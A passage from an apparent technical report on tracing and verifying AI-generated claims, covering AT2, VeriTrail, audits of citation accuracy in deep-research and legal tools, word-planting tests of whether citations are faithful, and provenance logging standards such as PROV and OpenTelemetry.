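Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid new removals altogether. A language model contains many attention heads, components that give each earlier token a weight when the model computes the next one. Averaging these weights across all heads had worked for some models and failed badly for others. Their method, AT2, learns how much to trust each head:

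$$\text{score of source } s = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h} \cdot \text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

Here Attn is the weight that head *h* in layer *ℓ* gives to the source while the model writes the statement, and *θ* is the trust in that head. AT2 learns *θ* from 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, so training takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new statement takes less than half as long as one run. A team that would otherwise use 32 removals per statement saves computation overall after roughly 2,000 statements. In the tests, AT2 performed about as well as methods that make many removals for every example.

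Both methods need access that many organisations don't have. ContextCite needs the probability of a given answer, and AT2 needs data from inside the model. A company that rents a model through a service offering neither would have to rely on cruder experiments, such as removing a passage and asking the question several times. The published tests also used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear how well the scores work for today's largest models.

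### Answers built in several rounds

So far the model has read source passages and written an answer from them in one step, but some questions need more text than fits in a prompt. If a director asks what suppliers complained about last year, the answer may depend on thousands of emails, so five retrieved passages won't be enough.

Hierarchical summarisation divides the documents into chunks and has a model summarise each one. The model then summarises groups of summaries, and repeats this until one text is left.

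GraphRAG first builds an index. A model reads every chunk of text and extracts entities, such as people and companies, and the relationships between them. If several chunks mention the same entity, the model merges their descriptions of it. An algorithm groups related entities into communities, and the model writes a report on each community. When someone asks a question, the model drafts partial answers from groups of these reports and combines them into a final answer.

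When a model produces an answer over several rounds, it can add a claim that the sources don't support in any round, then treat that claim as fact in the next. Comparing the final answer with the original documents may reveal that a claim is wrong, but not which round introduced the error. Checking the answer against every intermediate text takes a lot of computation, because GraphRAG can produce more than 100,000 of them.

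Checking a claim against each intermediate text separately can also give the wrong result. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a claim that Company X bought two startups in 2020 to expand into healthcare. One intermediate text mentions an acquisition in 2020, another mentions a different acquisition that year, and a third says that the company's acquisition strategy in 2020 focused on healthcare. The three texts support the claim only when taken together.

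### How VeriTrail works

VeriTrail, which Metropolitansky and Larson developed at Microsoft Research, represents the whole process of producing an answer as a graph. Each node is a piece of text: a source passage, an intermediate text or the final answer. Arrows run from each input text to the text produced from it. When a model condenses five passages into a summary, the graph has six nodes and five arrows. The arrows never form a loop, so this is a directed acyclic graph. Each node also has a stage number that shows how far along the process it is.

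This only works if the system has kept its intermediate texts. Metropolitansky and Larson wanted to study book summaries, but some of the intermediate texts were missing, so they had to regenerate the higher-level summaries.

VeriTrail extracts claims from the final answer and checks each one separately, working backwards towards the sources. It first splits each claim into sub-claims, for example that Company X acquired two startups in 2020 and that these acquisitions were part of its expansion into healthcare. The sub-claims help the model recognise partial evidence, but VeriTrail gives a verdict only on the whole claim.

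It then takes the texts that fed directly into the final answer, splits them into sentences and gives each sentence an ID. A language model selects the IDs of all sentences that strongly imply that the claim or a sub-claim is true or false, and summarises those sentences. The program discards invented IDs, as described earlier. For Company X, the model should select sentences from all three intermediate texts.

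In another call, the model gives an interim verdict of Fully Supported, Not Fully Supported or Inconclusive. It receives the summary of the evidence from intermediate texts, because isolated sentences can be ambiguous. If a sentence came from a source passage, the model receives the full passage. Because it receives the evidence about Company X together, it can combine the two acquisitions with the healthcare strategy and return Fully Supported.

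VeriTrail then moves one step back. If the verdict is Fully Supported or Inconclusive, it examines only the inputs of the texts that yielded evidence, which keeps the search small. If the verdict is Not Fully Supported, it examines the inputs of every text it has just checked, in case the model overlooked something. It then repeats the selection and verdict steps.

VeriTrail traces some evidence to a source passage sooner than the rest. For example, the sentence about the healthcare strategy might come straight from a source, while the acquisitions come from a summary. VeriTrail then has to keep the source passage as evidence while it traces the summary further back. Otherwise, the next round would lack the healthcare evidence, and VeriTrail would wrongly reject the claim.

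The process ends when the only texts left to check are source passages that have already supplied evidence, and the latest verdict becomes final. It also ends, with a verdict of Not Fully Supported, if VeriTrail runs out of texts to check or reaches that verdict *q* times in a row, where the user chooses *q*. A low value takes less computation and flags more claims, while a higher value requires repeated confirmation before VeriTrail rejects a claim.

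To find where an error entered, VeriTrail goes back to the last round that ended in Fully Supported and reports the stage that produced the texts used as evidence in that round. Suppose the summaries give 2020 as the year Company X bought both startups, but a source passage shows that it bought one of them in 2021. The first round ends in Fully Supported and the second in Not Fully Supported, so VeriTrail reports that the error entered when the model wrote the summaries. A person can then use the sentences VeriTrail selected as evidence to find the summary with the wrong date.

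Microsoft's blog post *VeriTrail* follows two real claims from a GraphRAG run. One says that US legislators have made efforts to address the high cost of diabetes supplies. VeriTrail traced it through three intermediate texts to a quotation from a man named Stein, who said that North Carolina's General Assembly had legislation to cap insulin prices. It rated the claim Fully Supported in all four rounds. A strict reader might object that one state's bill on insulin is less than the claim suggests. The trail is useful even when the verdict is debatable, because here it lets the reader find that objection by reading only four sentences.

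The other claim is that problems with repairing electric car batteries contribute to weak car sales in China. The text used to produce the final answer said only that such problems "may also contribute" to weak sales, and did not mention China. A text one step further back said that battery disposal and repair affected China's electric vehicle market, but did not mention weak sales. With *q* set to 2, VeriTrail stopped there and located the error in the final answer, where the model had apparently combined the two statements and dropped the "may".

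### How well VeriTrail performed

Metropolitansky and Larson built two datasets. For FABLES+, older OpenAI models used hierarchical summarisation to summarise 22 books averaging 118,000 tokens, and the final summaries contained 734 claims. For DiverseSumm+, GraphRAG answered 20 questions over 1,479 news articles, and the answers contained 560 claims. The graphs averaged about 71 nodes for a book and 114,368 for a news question. According to the human labels, the sources did not fully support 14% of the claims about books and 26% of those about news.

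The comparison included NLI models and two models that received the book, or as many of the articles as would fit, in one prompt. Another baseline retrieved the 15 passages most similar to a claim and asked GPT-4o to judge the claim. VeriTrail also used GPT-4o for the results below. Macro F1 is a combined score that gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight. "Errors caught" is the share of unsupported claims that a method flagged, and "correct flags" is the share of its flags that were right. Each cell gives the result for books, then for news, in per cent.

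| Method | Macro F1 | Errors caught | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, *q* = 1 | 74.0 / 76.6 | 86.5 / 89.8 | 44.1 / 55.1 |
| VeriTrail, *q* = 3 | 84.5 / 79.5 | 70.8 / 55.9 | 75.6 / 84.5 |
| Retrieval and GPT-4o | 69.6 / 75.1 | 69.8 / 57.5 | 39.6 / 66.4 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (NLI) | 62.2 / 72.1 | 60.4 / 43.3 | 29.9 / 75.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, all text | 61.1 / 49.8 | 31.2 / 70.1 | 33.7 / 29.4 |
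| GPT-4.1 Mini, all text that fits | 60.7 / 62.9 | 17.7 / 29.1 | 68.0 / 60.7 |
| AlignScore (NLI) | 59.6 / 60.4 | 61.5 / 55.1 | 26.8 / 37.6 |
| INFUSE (NLI) | 40.5 / 20.0 | 82.3 / 100.0 | 17.0 / 24.6 |

VeriTrail had the best combined score on both datasets, but its results depended heavily on *q*. With *q* = 1 it caught nearly nine in ten errors, but more than half of its flags on books were false alarms. With *q* = 3 its flags were much more reliable, but it missed 44% of the errors in the news answers. That was slightly more than plain retrieval missed, though plain retrieval raised more false alarms. INFUSE caught every error in the news answers, but only because it flagged almost everything. The two models that read all the text are now old, and a current model might do considerably better.

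Metropolitansky and Larson tested a version of VeriTrail that kept the backward walk but chose evidence by similarity search instead of having a language model select the sentences. On the books, this version did worse than plain retrieval, which suggests that VeriTrail's gain there came from the model's selection. On news, both the walk and the selection helped. Even where the walk doesn't improve accuracy, it supplies the path to the source, which none of the baselines do.

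VeriTrail's cost depends heavily on the model. With GPT-4o, it cost $0.90 to $1.20 per claim on books and $1.22 to $2.12 on news. Plain retrieval cost $0.12 per claim on books and $0.04 on news, while human checking cost about $1.65 and $2.41. The news answers averaged 28 claims, so fully checking one with *q* = 3 would cost about $59, which might be reasonable for a board report but not for everyday questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and *q* = 1, the cost fell to $0.14 per news claim, or about $4 per answer, and Metropolitansky and Larson report that VeriTrail still beat the baselines. Microsoft describes VeriTrail as a research tool that is not commercially available.

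The researchers also read 120 of VeriTrail's mistakes. Some came from weak inferences. A summary described Harry as the husband of a character named Charlie, and the model accepted this because Charlie was looking forward to their reunion. In another case, the evidence showed that NATO's members had supplied weapons to Ukraine, but the claim was that NATO itself had also done so. The model identified this gap but still approved the claim. It also used outside knowledge when it accepted that Nvidia worked with other "tech giants", since no source had described Google's parent company or Oracle that way.

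False alarms often came from missing context. VeriTrail rejected a correct claim about Nike's sales in North America because the model selected the sentence about falling sales but not the heading several lines above it that named the region. In the books, it struggled when the evidence was spread over many chapters. Policies and contracts also have headings that limit what a clause covers and definitions many pages away.

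VeriTrail also assumes that the source documents are true. If the purchasing assistant had built its answer from summaries of the 2024 policy, VeriTrail could have traced the "yes" back to the €50,000 limit and returned Fully Supported at every step. Unlike ContextCite, it does not test what caused the model to make a claim, so the model may have produced even a fully supported claim in a different way from the one VeriTrail traced.

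VeriTrail's results suggest where the unsupported claims it caught tend to originate. In the book summaries, it most often traced them to the middle round, where the model first combined summaries with each other (47% of these claims). In GraphRAG, it most often traced them to the community reports (41%, compared with 22% for the final answer). Different versions of VeriTrail largely agreed on this pattern, but the human labels covered only the final texts, so nobody has checked whether VeriTrail identified the right stages.

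If the GraphRAG result is right, an organisation has reason to spend some of its checking budget on the community reports. GraphRAG writes these reports when it builds the index and reuses them for every answer. An invented detail in a report on a supplier could therefore appear in answers to many employees, and correcting one of those answers would not correct the report.

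## Do AI citations support the claims, and did the model use them?

Software can link every claim in an answer to a passage, but the tools people already use do this with mixed success. Since 2025, several teams have collected answers from these tools and checked whether the cited pages support the claims. A few others have tested whether the model used the pages it cites, which is harder to do, and the results are much harder to interpret.

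### Audits of deep-research tools

A deep-research tool runs many web searches for a single request and writes a long report with citations. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine public search and deep-research products on 303 questions in August 2025. Most were debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and the rest came from experts in fields like medicine and meteorology. Software split each answer into statements and downloaded the listed sources, and GPT-5 then made about 80,000 judgements of whether a source supported a statement. People also made 100 of these judgements by hand. GPT-5's had a correlation of 0.62 with theirs, so many of its individual judgements are probably wrong.

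In the results below, "unsupported statements" means the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports. "Citation accuracy" means the same as citation precision.

| Product | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
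| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

GPT-5's deep-research mode did far better than the rest, but some of the other figures look doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, Gemini's citation accuracy is 40.3%. Perplexity's average answer had about six citations, of which three or four were accurate, yet almost none of its roughly seven relevant statements had any support. Both can be true only if most of the accurate citations were attached to sentences that the judge considered irrelevant. About 15% of the source pages failed to open, and statements supported only by those pages presumably counted as unsupported.

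*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the consulting firm PwC, tested 14 newer models with a web-search agent. The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google nearly always cited a page that opened (at least 94% of the time) and usually one on the right topic (over 80%). But among these models, the share of citations where the page supported the specific claim ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who checks only that the page opens and is on topic would miss most of these failures.

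Onweller and colleagues call this last measure factual accuracy, but a true claim also fails if the cited page doesn't mention it. Their software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so some citations may have been marked as failing to support claims they were never meant to cover. The study drew on 130 queries, but each model may have been tested on fewer. The share of queries for which each model produced a cited report (83.3% for one, 16.7% for another) fits 30 queries per model and can't come from 130.

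Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls two of the models could make. With 2 calls, the sources supported 79% of GPT-5.4's cited claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With 150 calls, the figures fell to 17% and 58%, although the pages were still on topic. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. Longer research may instead lead to more claims that combine several pages, so that no single page fully supports them.

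### Where the errors come from

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three open-source systems that ranked at the top of a deep-research leaderboard in May 2026. In these systems, searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents write notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the report. On 20 tasks, citation recall (the share of sentences needing a citation that were supported by their citations) was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

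A sentence can fail this measure because it is invented, or because it is sound but its citation is missing or incomplete. Hirsch and colleagues separated these cases by working backwards from the final report, much as VeriTrail does, and comparing each agent's output with its input. In AI-Q, only about 31% of the errors in the final reports were hallucinations. In the rest, the system had the information but lost track of where it came from. MS-Agent also lost track of sources, sometimes citing the ID of an internal note that no reader could open. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, hallucinations made up 95% of the errors, and the system often attached an invented precise statistic to a source that did not contain it. These shares are approximate, because the automatic judge gave the same label as human annotators for 38 of 50 sentences.

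Agents that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in only 1% to 15% of the outputs checked. AI-Q's researcher, which combines several documents, made mistakes in 71% of its sentences. Hirsch and colleagues therefore replaced the researcher's notes with the original snippets. In a separate test, they told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. Each change raised recall from 64.5% to about 70% on a larger set of 50 tasks. The standard errors were three to four points, so the true gain could be smaller, but neither change made the reports noticeably worse.

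On the same 50 tasks, the unmodified AI-Q had a citation precision of 87.6% and a recall of 64.5%. A vendor could accurately advertise the first score and a critic could accurately quote the second, which helps explain why published audits seem to contradict each other. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions one benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

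All of these tools searched the public web. An assistant that retrieves five passages from a company's own files may do better, because it has less to combine and no paywalls to get past, or worse, because office documents often exist in several versions. A company could find out by having someone check a few hundred of its assistant's citations against the passages and count separately the links that fail, the passages on the wrong topic and the passages that don't support the claim.

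### AI search and legal assistants

Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, show that answers can become more accurate while their citations get worse. The start-up Oumi tested them for the *New York Times* on 4,326 searches. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy rose from 85% with the Gemini 2 model to 91% with Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to 40%.

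Google said the study had "serious holes". Oumi used GPT-5 to judge whether the answers were correct and its own model, HallOumi++, to judge whether the sources supported them. It says it adjusted the results for errors it had measured by hand. The questions came from SimpleQA, which Search Engine Land describes as a widely used benchmark for factual accuracy. A model may have learned many of the answers in training, so it can answer correctly without finding a page that supports the answer.

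A wrong citation from a legal research tool can lead to sanctions against a lawyer. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) recounts that in 2024 a Stanford team found that commercial legal tools using RAG, some of them marketed as free of hallucinations, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Those figures describe products from more than two years ago, and more recent evidence is thinner. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a US public defender said that the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis "often cite to cases that do not stand for the principles" they describe. The lawyer's example was an answer about temporary insanity in Missouri, where the cited case did not say what the assistant claimed.

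In October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. *Commit or Abstain?* also cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. We can't infer much from this count about how often specialist tools fail, because nobody counts the filings without errors. When the total was just over 400, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) attributed the reported incidents largely to consumer chatbots rather than legal research platforms. Newer models don't necessarily solve the problem, as *Commit or Abstain?* reports that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

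### Planting words in a passage

A citation can pass every audit above even if the model never used the source. A faithful citation must also point to a passage that causally influenced the statement. Wallat and colleagues derive two testable conditions from this definition. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach it another way, such as from other evidence or memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents, the citation should not change as long as the answer stays the same.

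Their experiment tests the second condition. They put questions from real users, each with five Wikipedia passages, to Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to produce cited answers. From each answer they took a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different document, and asked the question again. A name on its own supports no claim, so they reasoned that a model citing the altered document for that phrase must be matching words. Command R+ cited the altered document for the phrase in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but not cited in the first answer, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

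Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and added a control. They told the model to answer from five numbered passages and end every sentence with exactly one citation. They then took the four consecutive words with the most letters from each sentence with a citation and appended them to a passage that the sentence had not cited, leaving the cited passage in the prompt.

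One question was who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him, which says he played the part. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an unrelated Batman cartoon. When asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary.

A model might have cited the altered passage anyway, so they subtract the rate without the planted words:

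$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{not planted})$$

When the four words go into a retrieved but uncited passage, the second term is zero by design. Removing them restores the original prompt, and the model would write its original answer again because the software always picked the most probable token. When the words go into a passage brought in from another question, the model might cite that passage even without them. Khan and Bhuyan found that this happened in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

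| Model and questions | Retrieved but uncited passage | Unrelated passage |
|---|---|---|
| Command R+, Natural Questions | 57% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QAMPARI | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HAGRID | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RAGTruth | 2.9% | 2.1% |

The figures are raw rates for Command R+ and attributable rates for Qwen. The low rates on RAGTruth may be due to its passages, which come from the wider web rather than Wikipedia, or to its longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan cannot tell which.

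The control matters most when the words are planted in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan chose these passages because they were cited, so counting any citation of the passage gives 100% even without the planted words. The 79% to 90% measured with the planted words is therefore not evidence of word matching. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the sentence in question, the planted words had an effect of between 11 and 20 percentage points.

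### Why one study found 57% and the other 14%

The control explains none of the gap between 57% and 14.0%, since it subtracts nothing in that case. Some of the gap comes from which cases the researchers counted. Wallat and colleagues counted only the 63% to 70% of cases where they could find the original phrase in the new answer. Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, and they object to this filter because the model repeated its four words in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody had planted anything. If Wallat and colleagues had counted the excluded cases as not following the plant, their 57% would have been between 36% and 40%.

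That is still far above 14%, and differences between the models may explain the remaining gap. Command R+ is about fifteen times larger than Qwen and follows Cohere's own citation procedure, in which it first predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite. The citation rules also differed. Command R+ could cite several documents for one phrase, so it could add the altered document to the original citation. Qwen had to give exactly one citation per sentence, so it could cite the altered passage only in place of the original. Neither study tested these factors separately.

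The two studies' results for unrelated passages were similar, at 12% and 10.8% on questions from the same dataset. Command R+ therefore seems to be much easier to mislead mainly when the altered document is already on the right topic. This is normal in a company's files, where retrieval returns several documents about the same subject.

### What a planting test can prove

In the Ledger example, four words were enough to change the citation, but this doesn't show that the first citation was unfaithful. The model may have used the article about Ledger in the first run, then cited the cartoon summary in the second because the summary now contained the necessary wording.

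Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible explanation. They had told the model to use only the passages, and the planted words were in the cartoon summary, so citing it could count as following instructions. They have not checked by hand how often this explanation fits. Their abstract says that roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions is unfaithful, but they measured only that about one in seven moved when they planted the words (one in eleven on QAMPARI).

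A low score would not prove that a model cites faithfully either. A model could answer every question from memory and then attach the passage that best supports the answer. It would cite the article about Ledger both times, because a full sentence about the role is better support than four stray words. It would score 0%, even though every citation was a post-rationalisation. The planting rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of unfaithful citations. Wallat and colleagues add that their test assumes the inserted text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, which only examining the model's internals could confirm.

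The test does show that a model can cite a passage for its wording alone. This is a problem because an organisation's files contain many passages that repeat a claim's wording without supporting the claim, such as a meeting agenda with the item "limit of €30,000". A model that matches words may cite the agenda instead of the policy that sets the limit.

### Rewarding correct answers does not fix citations

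Developers increasingly train search agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters to make rewarded outputs more likely. For questions with known answers, the reward usually depends on whether the final answer is right. Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had trained this way from the same Qwen model. All three followed planted words about as often as the original model. The only statistically significant difference was that R-Search did 3 percentage points worse on RAGTruth.

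This makes sense because an agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage still earns the full reward. The study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, so it may have missed a smaller improvement. It also gave the agents fixed passages, although they had been trained to search for themselves, and Search-R1 declined to answer up to 52% of the questions on one dataset. Khan and Bhuyan propose penalising a model during training whenever its citation follows planted words. A model trained that way might learn to ignore stray phrases while still answering from memory, so its citations would also need a different test.

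### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of a model that decide whether to add a citation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one document and one question, for example "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and "What is the capital of Uganda?". The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it used it. After writing "Kampala", the model either opens a bracket for a citation or ends the sentence with a full stop. They then ran the same question with an unrelated document, which the model should not cite.

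Next they copied activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes, from one run into the other, one location at a time. They measured the effect with *D*, the model's score for the opening bracket minus its score for the full stop:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{unrelated}}}{D_{\text{relevant}} - D_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

If *D* is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the unrelated one and 1 after copying, the effect is 0.5, which means that copying at that location restored half of the tendency to cite.

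Whether the model cited the document depended on many components. An early layer processes the word "Uganda" in the document, and the result carries over to the same word in the question. Although the question is worded identically in both runs, van Dort and Heuss report that copying the activations at that word between runs was enough to restore or break the citation. The model therefore seems to register that the document and the question mention the same thing. Its internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive locations, although you would expect it to be if the model cited the document because it had found the answer there. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing may be a separate process alongside answering.

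The study tested this account by changing the strength of the components it had identified. Strengthening them by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening a more strictly selected set of components removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. On questions that needed several documents, the same approach raised the share of fully correct citations only from 0.1% to 2.4%, so the account is far from complete. The study covers one small model and did not trace how that model produced its answers, so it can't show that the answers were independent of the documents.

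Matching names would help explain the Ledger example, since the planted words included his name, but the connection is speculative. Khan and Bhuyan studied which of five passages a different model cites, while the parts van Dort and Heuss mapped determine whether the model cites a single document at all.

### Is a correct citation enough?

For checking a fact, a citation only needs to support the claim, even if the model didn't use the source to write it. People often write a sentence from memory and look up the reference afterwards, and nobody thinks worse of the reference. A lawyer who wants to know whether a court decided something can read the judgment, and an employee can check that the purchasing limit is €30,000. Knowing that the model used a source would help them little if the source didn't support the claim, since a model can rely on a passage and misread it.

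Wallat and colleagues reply that support is sometimes hard to judge. A reader who cannot fully assess a long medical or legal document may want to know whether the model used it. This is only a partial answer, because a model may use a document without interpreting it correctly.

The objection fails when someone needs to predict what the system will do after a source changes. As with the tender, updating a policy should change the answer only if the model relied on that policy. Suppose the assistant tells employees that the company must keep job applications for six months, and correctly cites the records policy. The model may have taken the figure from the policy, or it may have learned in training that six months is common, and the citation doesn't show which.

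It also fails when the organisation needs to know which documents influenced an answer. An assistant might take a figure from a confidential board memo and cite a public report that contains the same figure. The citation would be correct, but it would hide that the memo's figure had reached someone not allowed to read the memo.

Planting tests provide only indirect evidence about these cases, because they add words to a passage the model did not cite and leave the cited passage unchanged. To learn whether the answer about job applications depends on the records policy, the company has to test the first of Wallat and colleagues' conditions. It can change "six months" to "three months" in a copy of the policy, remove any other passage that gives the old figure, and ask the question again.

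## What must be recorded so that an answer can be reconstructed later?

To repeat the question about job applications with one detail changed, the company needs the original prompt, passages and model settings. An auditor who looks into the tender in 2027 needs the same material, plus a record of who approved the extension and what information that person had at the time. Much of this changes or disappears within months, so the software has to save it during the run.

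### The fields of a process record

Suppose the employee asks her question on 14 September 2026 and her manager approves the extension that afternoon. With invented details, the process record could look like this:

| Field | Entry for the tender question |
|---|---|
| User and permissions | Employee in purchasing; may open purchasing and all-staff folders |
| Query | "Can I extend contract 7731 by €40,000 without a new tender?" |
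| Model | Exact version, temperature 0, seed 100 |
| Prompt | Template version 12, with its full text |
| Index snapshot | Build of 13 September, which includes both policies |
| Retrieved passages | 2024 policy, version 3, clause 4.2 (score 0.86); four guidance notes (0.85 to 0.83). Next in line: 2026 policy, version 1, clause 4.2 (0.82) |
| Tool calls | Purchasing database, earlier extensions of contract 7731. Result: none |
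| Output | "Yes", with a citation of the 2024 policy |
| Human review | Manager saw the answer and the citation's title, did not open the passage, approved at 15:20 |

This record shows why the 2026 policy never reached the prompt. The index included it and the employee could open it, but it ranked sixth and the search kept only five passages. A record of only those five could not have shown this, so a few of the passages ranked just below the cutoff are worth saving too.

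The record should include the user's permissions, because many assistants search only documents that the user is allowed to open. Two colleagues can therefore ask the same question on the same day and get different answers.

Document versions are easy to neglect. A link to "Purchasing Policy" opens the current text, which may differ from the text the model received. *From Prompts to Contracts* (Ahn and Kim, 2026) describes an assistant that writes investment briefings on 25 listed Korean companies. For each source, the assistant stores a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file and that changes if anyone edits the file. It also stores a second hash for the text extracted from the file, and a page or line reference where available. The second hash is useful because conversion to plain text can lose a footnote or a table row, and the model receives only the converted text.

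Tool results go out of date even faster. A result such as "no earlier extensions" may be true on 14 September and false a week later. Ahn and Kim's assistant also records whether each source returned live data, a fallback copy or an error. This seems worth imitating, because an answer based on yesterday's copy of a database looks the same as one based on today's.

One edit to the prompt template can change thousands of answers. If someone adds the line "always give a clear yes or no", the assistant may stop mentioning exceptions. Ojewale and colleagues want organisations to version prompts, indexes and tool descriptions, and to record a name and a time with every change.

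The record of a human review should include what was on the reviewer's screen, not just that they approved the answer. If the interface hid the citations behind a button, the manager may have seen only a "yes" without its sources. If someone edited the answer before passing it on, the record should contain both versions. Even a log entry showing that someone opened a passage doesn't show that they read it.

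Saving all this takes little space. Five passages of 512 tokens come to about 10 kilobytes of text, so 10,000 questions would add roughly 100 megabytes a day if asked daily. Agents produce much more text, because each step may send the whole history to the model again. Many agents also write out their reasoning, which logs often include, although it may not reflect how the model reached the answer.

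### Entities, activities and agents

A table like this describes one run and doesn't connect it to a memo that repeats the answer. Provenance is the account of where a piece of information came from and what happened to it. *PROV-DM* (2013), from the web standards body the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides a general vocabulary for provenance with three basic types. An *entity* is a thing, such as a document. An *activity* happens over time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for what happened, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

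In the tender example, the model's run is an activity that *used* the passage from the 2024 policy, and the answer *was generated by* that run. The assistant is an agent that *acted on behalf of* the employee. In PROV, someone who delegates work keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

Things that change are difficult to record, so W3C lets one object correspond to several entities. For example, a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge can be separate entities. The two versions of the purchasing policy would also be separate entities, with the 2026 version marked as a *revision* of the 2024 one. A program could then check every cited document for a later revision before the answer reaches the employee. This check would have caught the tender error if someone had entered the revision link.

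PROV also distinguishes use from derivation. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes a paint but never puts it on the canvas. The artist used the paint, but people wouldn't normally say the painting derives from it. Derivation requires some influence, and PROV doesn't specify how to establish it. Similarly, an AI system may retrieve a passage and cite it in an answer that the passage didn't influence. Software can safely record that the run used the 2024 policy. If it automatically adds that the answer *was derived from* the policy, the record includes a claim of influence that nobody has tested.

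### PROV-AGENT

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji et al., 2025) extends this vocabulary to AI agents. It adds types for the agent, its tool runs and its calls to a model. Each model call uses a prompt and a particular model with its settings, and produces a response attributed to the agent. Ordinary steps in the same workflow, such as a simulation or a database query, go into the same graph.

The test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several options for the next one, and GPT-4o helps choose between them. Each choice feeds into the next, so a mistake on layer 2 can affect everything above it. A user can follow the graph backwards from a bad decision to the prompt, the response and the sensor data, or forwards to every later decision that depended on it.

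The purchasing team could use the forward search to trace the 2024 policy to the answer, the memo and any decision based on it, but only if each piece of software recorded its own step. Copying an answer into an email leaves no link for the search to follow.

PROV-AGENT is an early prototype. The live connection to the printer's sensors was still under development, so Souza and colleagues ran their example queries on a workflow that imitates it. They do not report how much the recording slows a system or how often it misses a step.

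PROV also has no direct way to express that a passage supports or contradicts a claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for AI agents, explains that these relations depend on comparing content, whereas PROV records how things were produced. An organisation therefore has to add its source trace to the graph. A complete graph for the tender would show that the run used the 2024 policy and that the 2026 policy contradicts the answer.

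### OpenTelemetry's conventions

PROV describes what happened in general terms, but engineers also need to agree on field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, standardises how software reports its activity so that monitoring tools from different vendors can read the same data. It records an operation, such as a search or a model call, as a *span*.

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists names for many of the fields in the table above, including the instructions, the search query, the retrieved documents and the tool calls with their results. It also has separate fields for the model that the software requested (`gpt-4` in its examples) and the model that responded (`gpt-4-0613`). An investigator needs the second field because a vendor can switch the requested name to a newer model.

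The list lacks some of the fields that matter most for the tender. OpenTelemetry recommends recording at least an ID and a relevance score for each retrieved document, but if the purchasing policy keeps its ID when someone updates it, those two fields won't show which version the model received. There are fields for a prompt's name and for evaluation scores, but none for the prompt's version or a manager's approval. A company can add its own fields, but other tools won't be able to interpret them.

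The conventions are also unfinished. According to the software vendor Greptime (2026), the span for retrieval was not added until release 1.40, and an earlier release had renamed the field for the model's provider. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to their own repository. Wang (2026), writing for the vendor TrueFoundry, reported that as of 21 August the repository still marked them as "Development" and had no official release. A search for a new field name will miss records that use the old one, so a company that keeps logs for years should note in each record which version of the conventions the record follows.

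### Approvals and waivers

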